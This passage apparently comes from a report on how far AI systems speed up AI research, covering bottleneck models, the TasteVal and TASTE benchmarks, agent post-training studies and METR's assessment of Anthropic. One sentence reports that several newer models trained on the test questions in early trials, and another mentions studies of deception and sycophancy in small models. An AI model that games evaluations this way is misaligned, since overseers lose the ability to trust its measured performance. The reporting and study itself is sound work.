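The basic model assumes that AI does all the research. If steep returns appear in only a few domains, AI might do some of the work extremely fast while the rest stays at human speed. Suppose AI speeds up a share $s$ of research work by a factor of $k$ and the rest doesn't change. The whole then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If AI does 70% of the work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.7% of the original total time, while the rest still takes 30%. Research therefore takes 30.7% as long, which makes it about 3.3 times faster. Making the accelerated part instantaneous would hardly increase the speedup.

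| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up at 100-fold | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Extending AI to the remaining tasks therefore soon matters more than improving it at tasks it already does. The formula also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining work. If they lack the skills for that work, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the overall pace might not increase at all.

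A 3.3-fold gain is large but happens only once. For self-improvement to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more of the work as it improves. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research produces runaway growth despite these bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce "growth spurts". If two parts of a training process each use half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total compute falls by almost half. Doubling that part's efficiency again would save less than 1% of the remaining compute. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, however good the AI that rewrites it.

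They also calculate how much AI would have to help for today's mixed teams of people and AI to start a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. If research returns are 1, those 7 points must also triple research effort to sustain the acceleration, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

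They estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point, which suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. The threshold is just as uncertain. If research returns were 1.9, the top of the range that Ho and Whitfill found, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the estimated effect. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each further point to help more than the last as AI takes on more of the research.

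### Whether more labour can make up for fixed compute

Even a fully automated workforce needs chips to run experiments. With ten times as many researchers and the same amount of compute, each researcher has a tenth as much to experiment with. How much this matters depends on whether more thought can replace some of the experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. They combine experimental compute $K$ and labour $L$ into research effort with the formula

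$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. Labour can replace compute well enough for effort to keep growing when $\sigma$ is above 1, but compute eventually becomes a hard limit when $\sigma$ is below 1. The table assumes equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Condition for runaway growth |
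|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | Unlimited | $r$ above 1 |
| 1 | 10 times | Unlimited | $r$ above 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times | Improvements must get easier to find |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | Improvements must get easier to find |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | Improvements must get easier to find |

The last column is based on Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider it implausible that improvements would get easier to find as software advances, because human researchers alone could then cause an intelligence explosion.

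Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from how much compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. A strong shift suggests that compute and labour can replace each other. In this version of the model, the estimate is 2.58, which would allow a software-only explosion if $r$ is above 1.

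In their second version, the input is the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that experiments of this size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. With this input, the estimate of $\sigma$ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that more researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

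The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments a company could run constant, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

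Neither version is clearly more trustworthy. The first uses somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the first version described research correctly.

Better software doesn't remove the limit in the second version. It makes each experiment more powerful for the compute it uses, but it does the same for the final training run, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. Researchers could get around this limit by learning more from small experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. For this to sustain the loop, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions. They could also focus on work that needs little compute, such as prompts and tools, or stop unpromising experiments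 early.

A bottleneck can still allow a large acceleration. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers $\rho = -0.2$, which corresponds to the 0.83 in the table. Even unlimited superintelligent labour would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That rules out infinite growth, but a year of progress would take less than two weeks.

Training time could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. But the part used to shorten training can't also improve the next model, so the loop would run more slowly than the basic equation suggests.

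All these limits apply to software progress on a fixed number of chips. But better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and AI can help design better ones. Forethought cites research returns of about 5 to 7 for computing hardware, well above most estimates for software. A feedback loop that includes hardware could therefore accelerate even if the software loop alone would fade. It would start more slowly, because building chip factories and data centres takes years.

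### Which steep domains lead to better AI

A domain can have steep returns without contributing to this loop. The table sorts the main examples by how they could improve the next AI system.

| Domain | Contribution to better AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | Direct: training, data processing and experiments all depend on it | Choosing experiments and waiting for their results |
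| Kernels | Direct: faster kernels free up compute | The maximum speed of the chip |
| Formal proofs | Mostly indirect: proof checkers can supply rewards for training | Few theorems make AI cheaper or better |
| Board games, protein structures and weather | Very little, apart from methods that carry over | The results themselves don't improve AI software |
| New architectures and training methods | Direct and potentially large | Expensive tests at full size |

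Coding is the strongest candidate for driving rapid self-improvement because it takes up a large share of AI research and a computer can check much of it quickly. But better code doesn't guarantee better research. An AI that implements ideas 100 times faster still has to choose good ones, and results from small experiments may not hold for large models.

Better kernels also help improve AI, but they have limited room for improvement, so they are more likely to produce short bursts of growth than lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to test but are the improvements most likely to have room for many more doublings.

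Proofs have shown some of the most striking returns to compute, but most of these results don't directly help AI improve itself. A record elliptic curve doesn't make training cheaper, and neither does the new matrix multiplication bound in its current form. Proofs may contribute most as training problems, since a computer can check the answers. It is much less clear whether skill at proofs carries over to designing experiments.

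Better training data could matter more than any of these. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. AI could help by designing new tasks for reinforcement learning, something developers are only beginning to do well. For subjects such as biology, however, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

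AI research could therefore accelerate without other work speeding up as much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value across many kinds of work. The feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities. Systems might become superhuman at optimising software and proving theorems while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. But a narrow system could also discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would quickly lead to progress in broad abilities.

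## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

Economic models require an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research, and they have relied heavily on engineers' own impressions for it. More direct evidence appeared in 2026, when researchers gave AI systems research tasks and measured the results, and figures on the pace of progress came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### How TasteVal measures research skill in hours of compute

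*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design and interpret experiments for a given problem. The eight tasks include choosing training data, pre-training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested only describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on one H100 chip and reports the result. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

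Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. They then compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's chip time to reach score } S}{\text{model's chip time to reach score } S}$$

Here $S$ is the lower of the two final scores. If a model needs 20 hours to match the expert's 40-hour score, its multiplier is 2. If the expert needed only 10 hours to match the model's 40-hour score, the model's multiplier is 0.25. Because experiments run one at a time on one chip, a multiplier of 2 means the model needs half the time on the same hardware, but doesn't imply that half the hardware would be enough.

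GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost an average of \$282 per run, compared with \$9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

Final scores rose more steadily, doubling about every 15 months with no clear acceleration, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the best expert. Its multiplier of 2.3 means that it matched the expert's score after about 17 hours of chip time, and the other 23 hours added the 14%. This gives a returns exponent for experimental compute of roughly 0.16. The estimate is rough because it combines two averages and depends on the weak solution that Jaffe and Sherburn chose as the zero point. With an exponent this low, a slightly better score takes much more compute, so the multiplier can rise much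 faster than the scores.

Newer models make better use of a long compute budget. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the first 30 hours of chip time in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

### Buying better experiments with more thinking

The tokens the tested model writes don't count toward the 40-hour limit, so the model can think for longer to make each experiment more useful. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this by running Claude Opus 5.0 at three effort settings. They also built a version called Super-Think, which must keep working during an experiment until it has written 200,000 tokens or the experiment finishes.

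| Opus 5.0 setting | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Maximum effort | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Super-Think (six tasks only) | 2.11 | 1.29 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it leaves out two tasks. On the same six tasks, Super-Think used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently as the maximum setting, for 53% more total cost. That is a returns exponent of about 0.76. But the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the exponent could be anywhere from −0.35 to 1.8. Six tasks are too few to tell whether the extra thinking did slight harm, had super-linear returns, or anything in between.

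The exponent is also for total cost, which includes chip time and the model that writes the code. If most of the extra money was spent on thinking, thinking tokens rose by more than 53%, and the exponent for inference compute is below 0.76.

In its transcripts, Super-Think often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment, set conditions for stopping early and searched the research literature more widely, which may explain how the extra tokens help. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the newer Opus 5.5, which cost about 30% less. The gain from Super-Think equals 1.4 months of ordinary progress on Jaffe and Sherburn's trend.

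Whether extra thinking saves money depends on how expensive the experiments are. Based on the published costs, Super-Think cost very roughly \$140 more per run and saved about 11 hours on a chip that rents for \$2.50 an hour, or \$28. For an experiment on 1,000 chips, saving the same time would be worth about \$28,000. Extra inference compute could therefore be a bargain for a company that runs large experiments, if the gain carries over from one chip to a thousand, which nobody has tested.

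The tasks are also easier to learn from than much real research, because every submission gets a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

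Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. None of 540 final submissions by models contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained no new components either, so the limit of 40 hours on one chip may be part of the reason. The models were worse than the strongest experts at telling real improvements from luck. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

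Jaffe and Sherburn used their results to add research taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-improvement. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equivalent to 15% more experimental compute per point. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If people still received a third of the money, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because they depend on a trend from eight small tasks holding in a frontier laboratory.

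### Agents that keep refining their first strategy

An agent gains little from more tokens if it spends them on the wrong plan. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents tasked with post-training a small language model to score better on a benchmark. They examined 1,338 published attempts, each with ten hours on one H100. They separated changes of strategy, such as switching from imitating example answers to reinforcement learning, from changes of execution, such as adjusting the learning rate or fixing a bug.

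The agents nearly always kept their first strategy. They changed strategy between consecutive training runs only 74 times out of 3,557 (2.1%). The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the problem. Anthropic's Claude Code began by retraining all of the model's parameters in 72% of cases, while OpenAI's Codex CLI began by training only a small share of them in 90% of cases.

Lim and colleagues then ran their own experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, on three benchmarks of rising difficulty: GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems. They gave the agent a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its results. With this help, it used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as it did alone. It closed 75% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's post-trained version, compared with 49% without help.

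| Benchmark | What the extra tokens bought | How the gains tailed off |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1 point per 0.9 million tokens | 51.8 points in the first half of the budget, 9.8 in the second |
| GSM8K | 1 point per 3.7 million tokens | About 90% of the gain in the first half; the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points |
| AIME 2025 | 1 problem for about 14 million tokens | The gain is within the random variation of the test |

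Lim and colleagues conclude that extra compute quickly reaches a ceiling on hard problems. The token counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 14 million tokens per problem is about 4.2 million per point. That is close to the GSM8K average and below the 5.2 million per point used in the last part of the GSM8K budget. The more worrying result is that the AIME score stayed near zero while the developer's own version scored 33%, which shows that much better training was possible.

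These curves don't isolate the returns to inference compute either. They follow each run over time, so chip time rose along with tokens, and the agents that used the most tokens also had the journal and the other aids.

The evidence about strategy is more convincing. The main agent adopted all 22 of the diagnosing agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, the journal recorded that progress had stalled, and the agent wrote a reinforcement learning program but never ran it.

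The researchers next copied one unfinished run for each benchmark and told each copy to switch to a specific new strategy. With the same remaining budget, the copies beat the originals on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its existing plan every time. A human review before training changed the first strategy, but the agent then stuck to the new one just as firmly.

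One sentence from a person thus helped more than millions of tokens. But the researchers chose both when to step in and which alternative to suggest, and they made only one such comparison per benchmark. They also used a fairly old model, because in early trials Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave erratic results or trained on the test questions. Newer models might change strategy more readily.

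### Measurable failures and the judgement of proposals

Agents do well when they can immediately measure whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Part of that advantage may come from trying many methods and keeping the best one, as in the mathematical searches described earlier.

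Models do much worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' earlier judgments 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

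Newer models haven't improved on this. Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

TasteVal and TASTE measure different things, so models can beat experts on the first and still fail on the second. On TasteVal, a model sees the result of each experiment and can recover from a bad idea, while on TASTE it gets one guess and no feedback. TASTE also treats the experts' preferences as the right answer, though a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. Finding out would require carrying out both proposals.

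Some kinds of judgement seem to be improving. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. But predicting the next result in a series is a much narrower task than deciding which research programme is worth a year's work, and neither TasteVal nor the post-training study tests how well models choose research problems.

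### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The companies' own records cover the whole research process, including the parts that are hard to turn into a test. Anthropic estimated in an August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

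METR then spent eleven weeks at the company, until late October. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR says could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'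 are. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more when progress first picked up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

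Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to estimate research returns. METR saw this material and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

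Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by one sudden step up, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that explanation less convincing.

In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

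### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling a company's overall progress takes far more than doubling its researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose algorithms used to provide a share $s$ of it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to supply the whole increase, so it must speed up by a factor of

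$$1+\frac{1}{s}$$

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* suggests a range of 60% to 80% for $s$, which gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, so research speed rises with the square root of labour. Making this research two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas get harder to find, the labour gain also has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, and Cotra's final guess is a gain of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

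The two figures agree well, but both are uncertain. The square root is an assumption, and if labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the required gain could be much larger or even unattainable. But AI that designs better experiments also gets more out of the available compute, an effect TasteVal's multiplier measures, so a smaller gain in labour would be enough.

Anthropic's code output also suggests this. The company reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, each researcher's effective output would have at least doubled under all the standard models considered. That is a big assumption, since AI may write longer code or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa notes that some METR colleagues disagree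 with the conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to its October report, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

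A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take another view. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

### How both records could be right

The simplest explanation is that AI helps Anthropic more than it helps Google DeepMind. The companies have different models, ways of working and amounts of compute per researcher.

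The difference may also be smaller than the headlines suggest. AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much, because coding is only one part of the work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raises the overall pace of progress by only 15% to 20%. On an index that normally gains 12 points a year, that would add about two points a year, which is easy to miss when each new model lands a little above or below the trend. The lower estimates for Anthropic from METR's alternative analyses, 1.1 to 1.4, aren't far from that 15% to 20%.

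AI could also be helping a great deal even if there is no speed-up. Suppose that each year the next advance becomes 20% harder to find and AI makes researchers another 20% more productive. The index then rises at a constant rate, but without AI it would have slowed. So Kavukcuoglu could be right that AI was a major factor in the gains even if they came no faster than before, as the October report found. The two accounts may also differ because the interview came later and may have referred to newer models.

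The indexes miss much of what matters for self-improvement. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, where automated researchers do best, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. A company could double its pace on such tasks while its models still chose between research proposals about as well as chance. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

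Google DeepMind's 88% figure counts the changes in which a person took part, but doesn't measure how long that person spent. Approving a plan in two minutes and rewriting half the code each count as one human contribution.

Neither record is enough to estimate a returns exponent, because training compute, experimental compute, staff and AI assistance all changed together at both companies. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic withdrew that part of the assessment midway. A fair comparison would require scoring both companies' models on one index and knowing how much compute and labour each company put into research in each period. The companies keep most of those figures private.
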